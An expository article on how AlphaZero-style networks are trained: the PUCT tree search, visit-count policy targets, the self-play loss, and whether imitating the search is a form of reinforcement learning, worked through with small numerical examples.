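# The training targets of AlphaZero-style networks and what each part of the network is pushed to learn

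## The network, the search and the loop that trains them

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone and beat a champion program in each. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented it as a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, the Go program described earlier that year in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues). Both programs combine a neural network with a tree search. The network takes in a position and gives a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and score the available moves, and the program plays a move with a high score. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer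 to the search's scores and its predictions closer to the results of the games. An AlphaZero-style network is any network with these two outputs and this kind of training.

The network can also play alone, by choosing the move to which it gives the highest probability. This is called the raw network, and the network and search together are called the search player. In DeepMind's tournament, AlphaGo Zero's raw network reached an Elo rating of 3,055, while its search player, with five seconds per move, reached 5,185. A gap of 200 Elo points means that the stronger side wins about 75% of the time. The search player's moves are therefore usually much better than the raw network's, which makes them worth training the network to copy.

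### A trunk and two heads

DeepMind writes the network as a function, (p, v) = f_θ(s). Here s is the position, θ stands for the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers), p is the list of move probabilities and v is a single number. In AlphaZero, v estimates the expected result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win.

Both outputs share most of the network's layers, which are called the trunk. In the smaller AlphaGo Zero network the trunk has 39 layers, nearly all of them in residual blocks. Each block is a pair of convolutional layers whose output is added to the block's input. The trunk's output goes to two small branches. The policy head, two layers deep, produces 362 numbers in Go, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The value head, three layers deep, produces v. Both heads can use whatever the trunk computes about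 captures, threats or territory.

The design can use different types of trunk. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero's methods. In this network, a transformer replaces the convolutional tower and feeds a policy head and a value head.

### One simulation of the search

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It builds a tree one simulation at a time, with the current position at the root. For every move a from every position s in the tree, it stores four numbers: the visit count N(s, a), the number of simulations that have taken that move; the total W(s, a) of the evaluations those simulations returned; their mean Q(s, a) = W(s, a) / N(s, a); and the prior P(s, a), the probability the policy head gave the move. Each simulation has four steps.

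Selection comes first. Starting from the root, the search repeatedly takes the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

U(s, a) = c_puct · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

This is the PUCT rule. The sum runs over all moves b from the position, so the square root grows with the total number of visits there, and the constant c_puct sets how much the search explores. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. U is higher for moves that the policy head rates highly, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. The policy head therefore guides the search from the start. The older UCT rule also balances success against novelty, but its exploration term contains no policy, as Plaat (2020) points out in *Learning to Play*.

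To illustrate the balance, suppose a position has had 100 visits and c_puct is 1. Move A has a prior of 0.5, 79 visits and a mean of 0.10, so its score is 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/80, or about 0.16. Move B has a prior of 0.1, 4 visits and a mean of 0.04, so its score is 0.04 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.24. The search tries B next, even though its mean is lower. If B's mean stays at 0.04, four more visits bring its score below A's and the search goes back to A. B can gather a large share of the visits only if its evaluations improve.

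Selection continues until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The search then expands this position by adding its legal moves to the tree with zero visits and setting their priors to the policy head's probabilities. The same network call supplies the evaluation, v, from the value head. Earlier Go programs evaluated such a position by playing fast, often random, moves to the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero dropped these playouts, and Plaat remarks that "Monte Carlo" has become a misnomer for this kind of search.

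The last step is backup. The search goes back along the path to the root, and for each move on it adds one to N, adds the new evaluation to W and recomputes Q. The evaluation changes sign at each level, since what is good for one player is bad for the other. Q is therefore the average of all the evaluations made beneath a move. Traditional chess programs instead use minimax, which passes up the value of the best line for each side. Silver and Hubert's team argued that averaging suits a neural network because the errors in its evaluations tend to cancel in a large subtree, whereas minimax carries the largest errors up to the root.

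AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these simulations for each move in training, and AlphaZero ran 800. The visit counts at the root then give the search's output, a probability distribution over moves, written π in the papers.

The search needs the rules of the game throughout, both to determine which position follows from each move and to give the true score of any simulation that reaches the end of a game. Late in a game, some of the evaluations behind π are therefore actual results rather than estimates from the value head.

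### The self-play loop and its loss

Training starts from random parameters, and the program plays both sides of every game. At each turn it runs a search, draws a move from the resulting probabilities π, and saves the position s with π. When the game ends, it adds the result z to every saved position, from the point of view of the player to move. Each training example is a triple (s, π, z). To keep the games varied, the program mixes random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of one quarter in AlphaGo Zero.

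A second process trains the network on positions drawn at random from recent games. For each example it computes the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it. The first term is the squared difference between the result z and the value head's prediction v. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's distribution π and the policy head's distribution p: multiply the logarithm of each move's probability in p by its probability in π, add up the products and reverse the sign. For a given π this term is smallest when p equals π. In the third term ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, and the constant c, set to 10⁻⁴ in AlphaGo Zero, makes large parameters slightly costly, which discourages the network from memorising its examples. AlphaGo Zero gave the value and policy terms equal weight.

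The updated network then guides the search in new games, which supply new training examples. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe each round as making the system slightly stronger and improving the quality of the next games. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network took over generating games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one. AlphaZero dropped this test and always generated games with the latest parameters.

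Most of the computation goes into generating the training examples. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to play games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. Its chess run produced 44 million games. The search made hundreds of network evaluations for each position, and nearly all of them affected the training data only through that position's list of visit counts.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

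Reinforcement learning is the study of how a system can learn to act from the rewards that follow its actions. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. The raw network has one policy, p, and the search player has another, π. The value of a situation is the expected reward if play continues under a particular policy, so a position's value can differ depending on whether the raw network or the search player plays both sides.

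A model of the environment is anything that lets a program find out what an action would lead to without committing to it. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines it as reversible access to the environment's dynamics, which means the program can try an action, return to the same situation and try another. In chess or Go, the rules are such a model. "Model" here does not refer to the neural network.

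Model-free learning has no such access. The program acts, sees what follows, has to continue from there, and improves its policy or values from that experience. Model-based learning uses a known or learned model and also trains a policy or value function that covers all situations. Moerland and colleagues classify AlphaZero as model-based learning with a known model. Liu and Wang (2026) make the same distinction in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* and built a model-free Go program, QZero. It trained without any search and, after five months on seven graphics processors, played at about the level of the original AlphaGo.

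These labels describe whole algorithms, but an AlphaZero-style network has two targets, which may need different labels. Plaat describes model-free learning of the evaluation function and model-based planning in the same system. Moerland and colleagues' diagram of the field is more exact. One arrow runs from planning to the training targets for a policy or value function, another runs from real-world data to those targets, and an algorithm can have both. Two narrower terms follow this division. Imitation of search is a training signal that pulls an output toward the result of a search over simulated continuations. Model-free pressure is a training signal built from what happened in play, with no simulated continuation in the target.

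The whole loop is called expert iteration. A network imitates a search that it also guides, so each improves the other. Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced the name in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), where they called the search the expert and the network the apprentice, and tested the method on the board game Hex. They and DeepMind developed the method independently in the same year. Anthony and colleagues say their first version, which had no value network, came out after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before that paper appeared.

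### Pressure, and three questions that identify it

A loss pushes each part of the network through its gradient. For a single training example, gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction −∇_θ l, in which the loss falls fastest. The pressure of a loss is the average of this direction over the training examples. The AlphaZero loss is a sum of terms, so its pressure is also a sum, and the policy term's contribution can be examined separately from the value term's. Pressure does not determine what the network ends up computing, because the network may lack the capacity to follow it and many different internal computations can lower the same loss.

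The information in a training target can come from continuations that a search simulated, from the moves and result of a real game, from the network's own estimates, or from a mix of these. Systems that look alike can differ greatly in which source they use. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) compares an AlphaZero baseline with another program that also trains a value function through self-play. The baseline's value target is the final result of the game. The other program uses the rules to find every position it could reach in one move, evaluates each with the current network and takes the best evaluation as the target. A game's result therefore enters its target directly only when the next move can end the game.

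The player that generates the training games determines which positions the network learns from and, if the target is a game result, whose play that result reflects. AlphaGo Zero took its positions and results from games played with search. Anthony and colleagues used search to label positions with moves, but they drew most of those positions, and the results for their value head, from games that the apprentice played without search. They did not have the computation to generate enough games with the expert, which used search. AlphaGo Zero, by their estimate, used about 100,000 times as much computation in training. Their value head therefore predicted the outcome of weaker play than the expert's, even though the policy targets came from search.

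In the AlphaZero loss, each head receives a gradient only from its own target, apart from the small penalty on parameter size, because v does not depend on the policy head's parameters and p does not depend on the value head's. The trunk receives gradients from both targets. No gradient passes back through the search, because π is a list of fixed numbers by the time training begins. The loss rewards the network for matching the output of a past search, but it has no term for how well the next search will play with the new priors and evaluations.

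## The policy target: matching how often the search visited each move

When a search ends, an AlphaZero-style program takes the visit count N(a) of each legal move a at the root and converts the counts into the policy target:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ).

The number τ is a temperature. At τ = 1, a move's probability is its share of the visits. Lowering τ shifts probability toward the most visited move, whose probability approaches 1 as τ approaches 0. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common schedule in which τ starts well above zero to encourage exploration and falls during training.

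A program could instead build the target from the mean evaluations Q(a), which the search also computes, but a single overly high evaluation can give a barely explored move the highest mean. A move collects many visits only if its evaluations stay good or if the policy head rated it highly to begin with.

### The loss and its gradient

The policy head first produces one unrestricted number for each move, called a logit and written h(a). A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, p(a) = e^h(a) / Σ_b e^h(b). The policy term of the loss is the cross-entropy

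L = −Σ_a π(a) log p(a).

Putting the softmax into this formula, and using the fact that π sums to one, gives

L = log Σ_b e^h(b) − Σ_a π(a) h(a).

The derivative of the first part with respect to h(a) is p(a), and the derivative of the second part is −π(a). So

∂L/∂h(a) = p(a) − π(a).

Gradient descent therefore lowers a move's logit h(a) when p(a) is greater than π(a) and raises it when p(a) is smaller, in proportion to the difference. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the parameters is Σ_a (p(a) − π(a)) ∇_θ h(a).

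The cross-entropy also splits into two parts, L = H(π) + KL(π‖p). The entropy H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a) measures how spread out the target is, and the network cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π to p, Σ_a π(a) log(π(a)/p(a)), is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is not symmetric. It grows without limit as p(a) approaches zero for a move that has weight in π, but it stays small when p puts a little weight on a move that has none in π. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) use this asymmetry to explain why a Leela Chess Zero network spreads probability over several candidate moves. They then fine-tune the network away from visit counts.

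### Three moves and 800 visits

Suppose that a position has three legal moves and that the search runs 800 simulations with τ = 1.

| Move | Prior p | Search value Q | Visits N | Target π | Gradient p − π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 200 | 0.25 | +0.35 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.175 | 80 | 0.10 | +0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 520 | 0.65 | −0.55 |

The raw network would play A, but the search found C better, so training raises C's logit and lowers the other two. If the logits could be adjusted directly, a step of size 1 would change the probabilities from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to about 0.50, 0.29 and 0.21. In practice, each step changes parameters that also affect the output for every other position, so matching a target takes many steps.

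The loss here is 1.745, of which 0.857 is the target's entropy and 0.888 is the KL divergence. If the policy head gave C a probability of 0.001, that move alone would contribute about 4.5 to the loss. Giving probability to a move the search never visited raises the loss much less. If the policy head put 10% on a fourth, unvisited move and divided the other 90% in the target's proportions, the loss would be only about 0.1 above its minimum.

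Suppose the program now plays C and loses the game sixty moves later. The target for this position is still 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65, and the gradient is still 0.35, 0.20 and −0.55. Both would be the same if the program had won, or if it had played B, which it does about one time in ten when it draws its move from π. The program fixed the target before it made the move, and nothing later in the game changes it.

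Game results affect later policy targets through the value head. If games that pass through positions like the one after C keep ending in losses, the value head learns to rate such positions lower. A later search then computes a lower Q for C and visits it less.

### Where the visits settle

The visit counts in the example follow from the PUCT rule. As the search switches between the moves, their scores draw level. With c_puct at 1.25, all three moves in the table end with a score of about 0.31. Writing u for this common score and N for the total number of visits, and ignoring the 1 in the rule's denominator, the balance is Q(a) + c_puct · p(a) · √N / N(a) = u. Rearranged, it gives each move's share of the visits:

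N(a)/N ≈ c_puct · p(a) / (√N · (u − Q(a))).

The value of u is whatever makes the shares add up to one, and it is always above the highest Q.

Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, show the scores converging in a game with two slot machines. One machine pays +1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and both pay −1 otherwise. The search never abandons the worse machine, but that machine's share of the visits shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the total number of visits. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that the balanced shares are the solution of an optimisation problem. They also prove that if the balanced shares stay constant during the search, each move's actual share differs from its balanced share by at most (k − 1)/(k + N), where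 k is the number of moves. For three moves and 800 visits, that is about 0.0025. In a real search, the values change as the tree grows, so the formula is less exact.

### What enters the target

The search uses the rules of the game as a simulator. If move C led by force to a checkmate that the search could reach, C's value would rise toward +1 even if the value head misjudged the position.

Nearly everywhere else, the evaluations come from the value head, and its errors pass into the policy target. Suppose that in the example the value head overrates the positions after C by 0.10 on average, so C's value should have been 0.20. With the correct value, the balance formula would give C about 11% of the visits instead of 65%. Training would still pull the policy head toward 65%, because the loss is the same whether the extra visits came from a good discovery or an evaluation error.

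The current prior enters as a multiplying factor. A has two and a half times as many visits as B, mostly because its prior is twice as large, since its search value is only 0.025 higher. The target therefore corrects the network's existing prediction, and the policy head is partly trained to reproduce what it already predicted. AlphaGo Zero also kept the relevant part of its search tree from one turn to the next, so some of the visits at the root could come from searches on earlier turns.

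Root noise is added to the prior before the search so that the search tries moves the policy head would otherwise rule out. In AlphaGo Zero the prior at the root was 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a), where η is a set of random probabilities, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, that puts most of its weight on a few moves. For AlphaZero, DeepMind set the distribution's parameter in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves, at 0.3 in chess, 0.15 in shogi and 0.03 in Go. Most of the moves added this way are bad, but their visits still count toward the target. In the example, a fourth move with a prior of 0.10 that came entirely from noise, and a search value of −0.20, would receive about 7 of the 800 visits. The target would then train the policy head to give nearly 1% to a move with a poor search value. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes this problem, and its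 Go program, KataGo, removes the surplus visits before training. Anthony and colleagues used no root noise in Hex, but their search tried every root move at least once, so the network never learned to disregard a move completely.

The temperature changes the target after the search has finished. With τ = 0.5 instead of 1, the same 200, 80 and 520 visits give 0.13, 0.02 and 0.85. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each game and a value close to 0 for the rest. Silver and colleagues' paper on the program uses the same π for choosing the move and for training. Read literally, this means every target after move 30 puts all its weight on the most visited move.

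The search budget determines how far the target can depart from the prior. With the same search values as in the example but only 50 simulations, the balanced counts would be about 28, 12 and 10, and A would still be the favourite. With 8,000 simulations, C's share would be about 88%. Wu reports that, in practice, a search with too few simulations usually stays close to the prior, so the policy head has little to learn from it. Informal experiments in Go suggested that the best number for training the policy is not far from AlphaZero's 800.

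Grill and colleagues list other ways that small search budgets distort the target. Visit shares are ratios of whole numbers, so after 50 simulations a move can have a share of 0% or 2% but nothing between. The counts are also slow to reflect a late discovery. If C starts to look strong only at simulation 700 of 800, it can gain at most 100 more visits, however good it is. The search can also correct a prior that is too low only for moves it has tried at least once.

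A small search budget can even make the policy worse. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of three moves with true values of 0, 0 and 1 and priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A player that draws its moves from the priors scores 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that tries the two moves with the highest priors and plays the better one scores 0, because it never tries the third. If this search's visit counts were the training target, the third move's target would be 0, and training would lower the probability of the only good move. Danihelka and colleagues add that AlphaZero works well with many simulations. The target therefore usually improves on the prior, but the method does not guarantee this.

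### When the policy stops changing

For a single position the policy gradient is zero when p = π, that is, when the search returns the distribution it started from. The balance formula shows when this happens. Without noise and at τ = 1, dividing a move's share of the visits by its prior gives

π(a)/p(a) ≈ c_puct / (√N · (u − Q(a))).

This ratio is larger for moves with higher search values. It can equal 1 for every move only if all moves have the same search value. Wu also notes that under the PUCT rule, visits are roughly proportional to the prior when the values are equal.

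If one move has a higher value than the others, its ratio is above 1 and its probability rises. Suppose the policy head learns the example's target exactly and the search values don't change. The next search starts from priors of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65 and gives C about 89% of the visits. The search after that gives it about 97%, and C's probability keeps rising toward 1. Under repeated training, the policy at a given position therefore settles when either the moves that still have probability have equal search values or a single move has nearly all the probability.

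Real training differs from this description in several ways. Search values change from one round to the next as the value head changes and the priors deeper in the tree improve. AlphaGo Zero drew its training positions from the latest 500,000 games, so many targets came from searches guided by older networks. Root noise pushes the policy toward uniform. When moves are equally good, each search's visits follow the noisy prior, so the average target over many searches is three quarters p and one quarter uniform, which equals p only if p is uniform. A low temperature has the opposite effect because it sharpens any preference among equally good moves until one dominates.

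A network with limited capacity can also stop improving before p equals π at any position. Training settles when the gradient averaged over all positions is zero, and the errors on different positions may cancel in that average. At a fixed point, the search no longer changes the policy, given the current value head and search budget, but the policy may still play poorly. For example, if both the prior and the value head underrate a winning sacrifice, the search may visit it too few times to correct the error.

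### The output of the search without its procedure

The policy target keeps only one number per legal move at the root and discards the rest of the search tree. Anthony and colleagues mention that the result of one of their 10,000-simulation searches fits in a vector of well under a kilobyte. This small size is a practical advantage because it makes the search easy to distribute over many machines.

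In the example, C might be better than A because of a sacrifice that wins back more material four moves later. The search tree contains that line, but the target records only C's share of the visits, 0.65. The target also doesn't show that the search overturned the network's first choice. A search that started from priors of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65 and found all three moves equally good would return the same target, and the loss would treat the two searches identically.

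The loss therefore rewards any computation that produces the right probabilities. A network might recognise a pattern of pieces that usually makes a sacrifice work, or it might represent the moves that follow and compare where they lead. When targets depend on events several moves ahead, a network that can compute some of those events has an advantage, particularly in positions unlike any it has trained on. But the policy term does not compare the network's intermediate steps with those of the search, so it does not favour visiting moves one at a time, keeping counts or averaging evaluations. If researchers find look-ahead inside such a network, the network did not get it by copying a record of the search's steps, because the training data contain no such record.

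### The chosen move or the whole distribution

An alternative is to train the network on only the move the search would play. In the three-move example, the target would be 0, 0 and 1, and the gradient would be 0.60, 0.30 and −0.90. This target would treat A and B as equally wrong, although the search visited A far more often than B.

Anthony and colleagues compared the two targets on a 9×9 Hex board. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges. The teacher was an ordinary MCTS with 10,000 simulations per move, random playouts and no neural network, so its strength stayed fixed. To get varied positions, they played many games with a weaker search of 1,000 simulations and took one position from each game. They then used the full search to label 100,000 of these positions, and trained one convolutional network on the most visited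 move and another on the visit shares.

The two networks predicted the teacher's move about equally well, with the first wrong in 47.0% of positions and the second in 47.7%. But the network trained on visit shares was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger in play, which corresponds to winning about 57% of games against the other. Both networks always played their most probable move, so the difference could not come from one playing more randomly.

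Anthony and colleagues attribute the advantage to what they call cost-sensitivity. If the search divides its visits almost evenly between two good moves, a network trained on visit shares is penalized only slightly for preferring the wrong one, so it can use its capacity on positions where a mistake matters. This fits the results, since the stronger network made slightly more errors and so must have made less serious ones. However, the experiment did not measure how serious individual errors were, and it covers one game on a small board. Visit shares also help in expert iteration, where the network's output becomes the prior for the next search, because that search benefits from sensible probabilities for all the moves, including those the current search would not play.

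They then continued training on visit shares only. In three more rounds, the latest network generated 100,000 new positions by its own play and the search labelled them. The extra data added 120 Elo points, and the final network won 87 of 162 games against the search that had labelled its training positions. That margin is too small to show that the network was stronger, but it does show that a single network evaluation can match the play of a 10,000-simulation search.

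### How far the raw network stays behind

AlphaGo Zero's raw network was far weaker than its search player. The raw network was rated 3,055 and the search player 5,185, a gap of 2,130 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the raw network would win about one game in 200,000. Training had still made it strong compared with other programs. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, searched with 176 graphics processors and was rated 3,144 in the same tournament. The raw network came within 89 points of that with one evaluation per move.

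The 2,130-point gap overstates how badly the policy head matched its targets. The search player had five seconds per move in the tournament, while the searches that produced the training targets took about 0.4 seconds, so the raw network was compared with a stronger player than the one it had learned to imitate. Silver and colleagues give no tournament rating for the shorter search.

The search that produces the targets also improves with the network, unlike the fixed search used for training in Hex. When Anthony and colleagues used their final network to guide the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the original search, which the network alone had only equalled. Doubling the number of simulations in the original search gave it a win rate of just 56%. Even after a network has learned all it can from one search, it can still be far weaker than a new search that it guides.

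This kind of training can also achieve more than the 2017 ratings show. Miłosz and colleagues describe a later Leela Chess Zero network whose policy head learned from visit counts. It plays at human master strength with a single evaluation per move and solves 93.9% of 100,000 chess puzzles.

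## Whether imitating a search is a form of reinforcement learning

In *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, Grill and colleagues worked out what distribution the search's visit counts approximate, and concluded that training the policy head on it is a standard reinforcement-learning update. They reject the view that the policy head does supervised learning and any reinforcement learning happens elsewhere in the program. That view is based on the training loss, which is a cross-entropy with no reward in it, much like an image classifier's.

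### The argument that the two are the same

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms improve a policy by solving a small optimisation problem in each situation. They estimate a value q(a) for every available action and look for a new distribution y that maximises

q·y − R(y, p).

Here q·y = Σ_a q(a) y(a) is the expected value of an action drawn from y, p is the current policy, and R is a penalty for moving away from p. With no penalty, the solution is to take the action with the highest estimated value, which is classical policy iteration. The penalty is useful because value estimates contain errors, and jumping straight to the highest estimate often makes training unstable. An algorithm that takes one gradient step toward the solution, instead of adopting it fully, is a policy-gradient method. The whole family is called regularised policy optimisation and includes several well-known model-free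 algorithms.

Grill and colleagues prove that AlphaZero's search approximately solves a problem of this kind:

maximise q·y − λ·KL(p‖y), where λ = c√N / (k + N).

q(a) is the search's mean evaluation of move a, p is the prior, c is the constant in the PUCT rule, N is the total number of visits and k is the number of legal moves. The weight λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a longer search depends more on its values and less on the prior.

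The solution has a simple form. When y(a) increases slightly, the objective changes at the rate q(a) + λp(a)/y(a). At the maximum this rate must be the same for every move, since otherwise shifting a little probability from one move to another would raise the objective. Writing α for the common rate gives

y(a) = λ p(a) / (α − q(a)),

This is the earlier balance formula for visit shares, with α in place of u.

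The PUCT rule moves toward this solution one visit at a time. If y(a) is a move's share of the visits (counting one extra visit per move to avoid division by zero), the rate q(a) + λp(a)/y(a) equals the move's PUCT score. The search visits the move with the highest score, which is the visit that raises the objective fastest, given the search's current values. AlphaZero's designers had arrived at the rule without this theory.

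The remaining step is to fit the network to the solution. The model-free algorithm MPO (maximum a posteriori policy optimisation) also does this. It solves a penalised problem in each state, then trains its policy network toward the solutions. AlphaZero's cross-entropy loss trains the policy head toward an approximate solution of a very similar problem. On this argument, imitating the search counts as reinforcement learning if MPO does.

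### The three moves as an optimisation problem

In the three-move example, with c at 1.25 and 800 visits, λ is 1.25 × 28.28 / 803, or about 0.044. The probabilities add up to one when α is about 0.307, which makes y equal to 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65, the same as the visit shares. The table compares this solution with two alternatives.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Expected search value | Penalty | Objective |
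|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 (the prior) | 0.203 | 0 | 0.203 |
| 0.25, 0.10, 0.65 (the solution) | 0.263 | 0.030 | 0.233 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.298 | 0.143 | 0.155 |

Putting nearly all the probability on C would raise the expected value further, but the penalty would increase by more. The penalty becomes infinite if y gives zero probability to a move that has nonzero probability under the prior, so the exact solution gives every such move some probability.

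MPO's penalty reverses the order of the two distributions, giving KL(y‖p), and its solution is proportional to p(a)·exp(q(a)/λ). With the same λ, this would give 0.34, 0.10 and 0.56 in the example, which is similar to the result under AlphaZero's penalty. But MPO's penalty gives bad moves much less probability. A fourth move with a prior of 0.10 and a search value of −0.20 gets nearly 1% under AlphaZero's penalty and less than 0.001% under MPO's. Frankston and Howard suspect that the exponential form reduces the probability of the least-favoured moves too much.

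### Training on the exact solution

If visit counts work as a target because they approximate y, then y itself should work at least as well, and it should help most when there are few visits and the approximation is poor. Grill and colleagues tested this with a scaled-down version of MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which searches with a learned model instead of the rules. They used y as the policy target, to select moves inside the search tree, and to choose the action played.

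Eight copies of each program were trained on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions. With 5 simulations per action, the version with all three changes learned faster and reached much higher scores than the original. From about 24 simulations the two were comparable, and at 50 the new version was only slightly ahead. When the changes were made one at a time, most of the benefit at 5 simulations came from the new policy target. At 50 simulations the new target made no noticeable difference, and the remaining improvement came from using y inside the tree, where deeper positions still have few visits. A simulated running task with about 30 effective actions gave a similar pattern. The results match the theory's predictions, but the experiments did not include a board game.

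Frankston and Howard remove the visit counts from the target. Their search, RMCTS, allocates simulations in proportion to the prior, so the counts contain no information about which moves turned out well. It then works back from the ends of the tree to the root, computing y at every position. In Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, networks trained with this search matched those trained with the ordinary one in about a third of the time, so a policy head can learn what it needs from the search's values and the prior, without the counts. RMCTS is faster because it evaluates many positions at once on a graphics processor. With equal numbers of simulations, it is slightly weaker than the ordinary search. In 64 games of Othello with 256 simulations each, it lost by an average of 4 discs. With 512 simulations against 256, it won by 7 and still took less than a tenth of the time.

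### A policy gradient on the same three moves

The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, uses no value estimates and no search. The network plays a game by drawing moves from p. For each move a that it played, the program then multiplies the gradient of log p(a) by the game's result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For a softmax output, a move's logit changes in proportion to z·(1 − p(a)) if the network played that move and to −z·p(a) if it did not.

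| Push on the logit of | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the search, whatever the result | −0.35 | −0.20 | +0.55 |
| REINFORCE, after playing C and losing | +0.60 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| REINFORCE, after playing C and winning | −0.60 | −0.30 | +0.90 |
| REINFORCE, average over many games | −0.0015 | −0.008 | +0.010 |

After a loss with C, REINFORCE lowers the probability of C and raises those of A and B, while imitation does the opposite. In AlphaZero the search player chooses the moves, so a policy gradient would need a correction factor of p(C)/π(C), here about 0.15, which makes the update smaller but does not change its direction.

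REINFORCE and imitation disagree over the update from a single game. If the average result after each move equals its search value, the mean REINFORCE push on a logit is p(a)·(q(a) − q·p) (the last row of the table). Like imitation, this raises the logit for C and lowers those for A and B, but it is much smaller than the noise from individual games. REINFORCE would need about 950 games from this position for the average push on C to be as large as its standard error. Imitating the search gives a large push in a consistent direction after one turn.

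Imitation gives separate credit to moves that nobody played, and policy gradients can too if they have a value for every move. REINFORCE has no such values, so after a loss with C it raises A and B in proportion to their priors, regardless of which is better, whereas the search used for imitation has evaluated both. *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2019) derives a policy-gradient update that takes these values from a tree search. This update computes the last row of the table directly, without averaging over games.

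They wanted policies that people could extract strategies from, and they considered visit counts a poor target for this because every count partly reflects exploration. Their objective has no exploration term, so for a single position it is highest when all the probability is on the best move. Across a range of board games, the resulting policies were at least as strong as those trained on visit counts, and significantly stronger in some games. The policies were simple functions of hand-designed kinds of features, so the result may not hold for a deep network.

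The method has a weakness that cross-entropy avoids, which is that its push on a move is proportional to the move's current probability. If C's prior were 0.001 instead of 0.10, the push on C would be about 0.0001, whereas a cross-entropy loss with a target of 0.65 would push by 0.649. Soemers and colleagues encountered this problem in Yavalath, a game in which four pieces in a row win but three in a row lose. Their program discovered the losing pattern first and learned to avoid it. When it later discovered the winning pattern, which contains three in a row, the probability of such moves was already so low that the policy barely learned to play them. Imitation has a related problem at an earlier stage, because a search may never try a move with a prior of 0.001, in which case the move's target is zero.

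In AlphaZero-style training, real results reach the policy target only through value estimates, except when a simulation reaches the end of the game. REINFORCE multiplies its update by the result directly, but many other model-free algorithms also use a value estimate between the result and the update. For example, MPO can take its q(a) from a critic, a network that learns from recorded experience to predict the value of each action.

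The main remaining difference from MPO is where the values come from. MPO uses a critic that has learned from what followed similar actions in the past, whereas a search tries out continuations of the current position. Grill and colleagues acknowledge this difference and describe their method as policy optimisation that uses a tree search to estimate q. They also compared it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used model-free algorithm. On a simulated running task with camera images as input, PPO scored 285, the reduced MuZero 887 and the version with exact solutions 882. The comparison does not isolate the effect of search, because PPO had a smaller network and learned only from recent experience.

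*Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's published performance on Atari without a deep search. It combines regularised policy optimisation with an extra loss that trains a model of the environment, and it acts directly from its policy network. The form of an update is therefore not enough to tell whether a deep search produced the values it uses.

### Whose play the values describe

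The average updates from a policy gradient and from imitation can also differ, however many games the network plays. Suppose C is a sacrifice that wins only if several precise moves follow. The search finds them and gives C a value of 0.30. The raw network, playing without search, finds them one time in five and loses otherwise, so its average result after C is −0.6. REINFORCE on the raw network's own games would teach it to avoid C, while imitation teaches it to play C, because the search values C as if the search would also choose the moves that follow.

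If A and B are worth the same to the raw network as to the search, learning the target exactly would lower the raw network's expected result in this position from 0.11 to −0.32. The training still helps the search player, which can follow up the sacrifice. It also leads the search player into the positions after C more often, where the policy head can learn the moves that make the sacrifice work.

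Soemers and colleagues designed an objective that scores a policy by letting it choose one move while the search chooses every move before and after it. A policy then gets credit for a good move even if it could not play the rest of the game well. An ordinary policy gradient would steer a limited policy away from parts of the game it cannot play well. They considered this a defect for their purpose because the policy would then misrepresent which moves are good.

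### When the search fails to improve the policy

Calling imitation a policy-improvement step suggests that the target is better than the prior. This is true of the exact solution y if we take the search values as correct. Setting y equal to p gives an objective of q·p with no penalty. The best y must do at least as well, so q·y is at least q·p + λ·KL(p‖y), and the expected search value cannot fall. In the three-move example it rises from 0.203 to 0.263.

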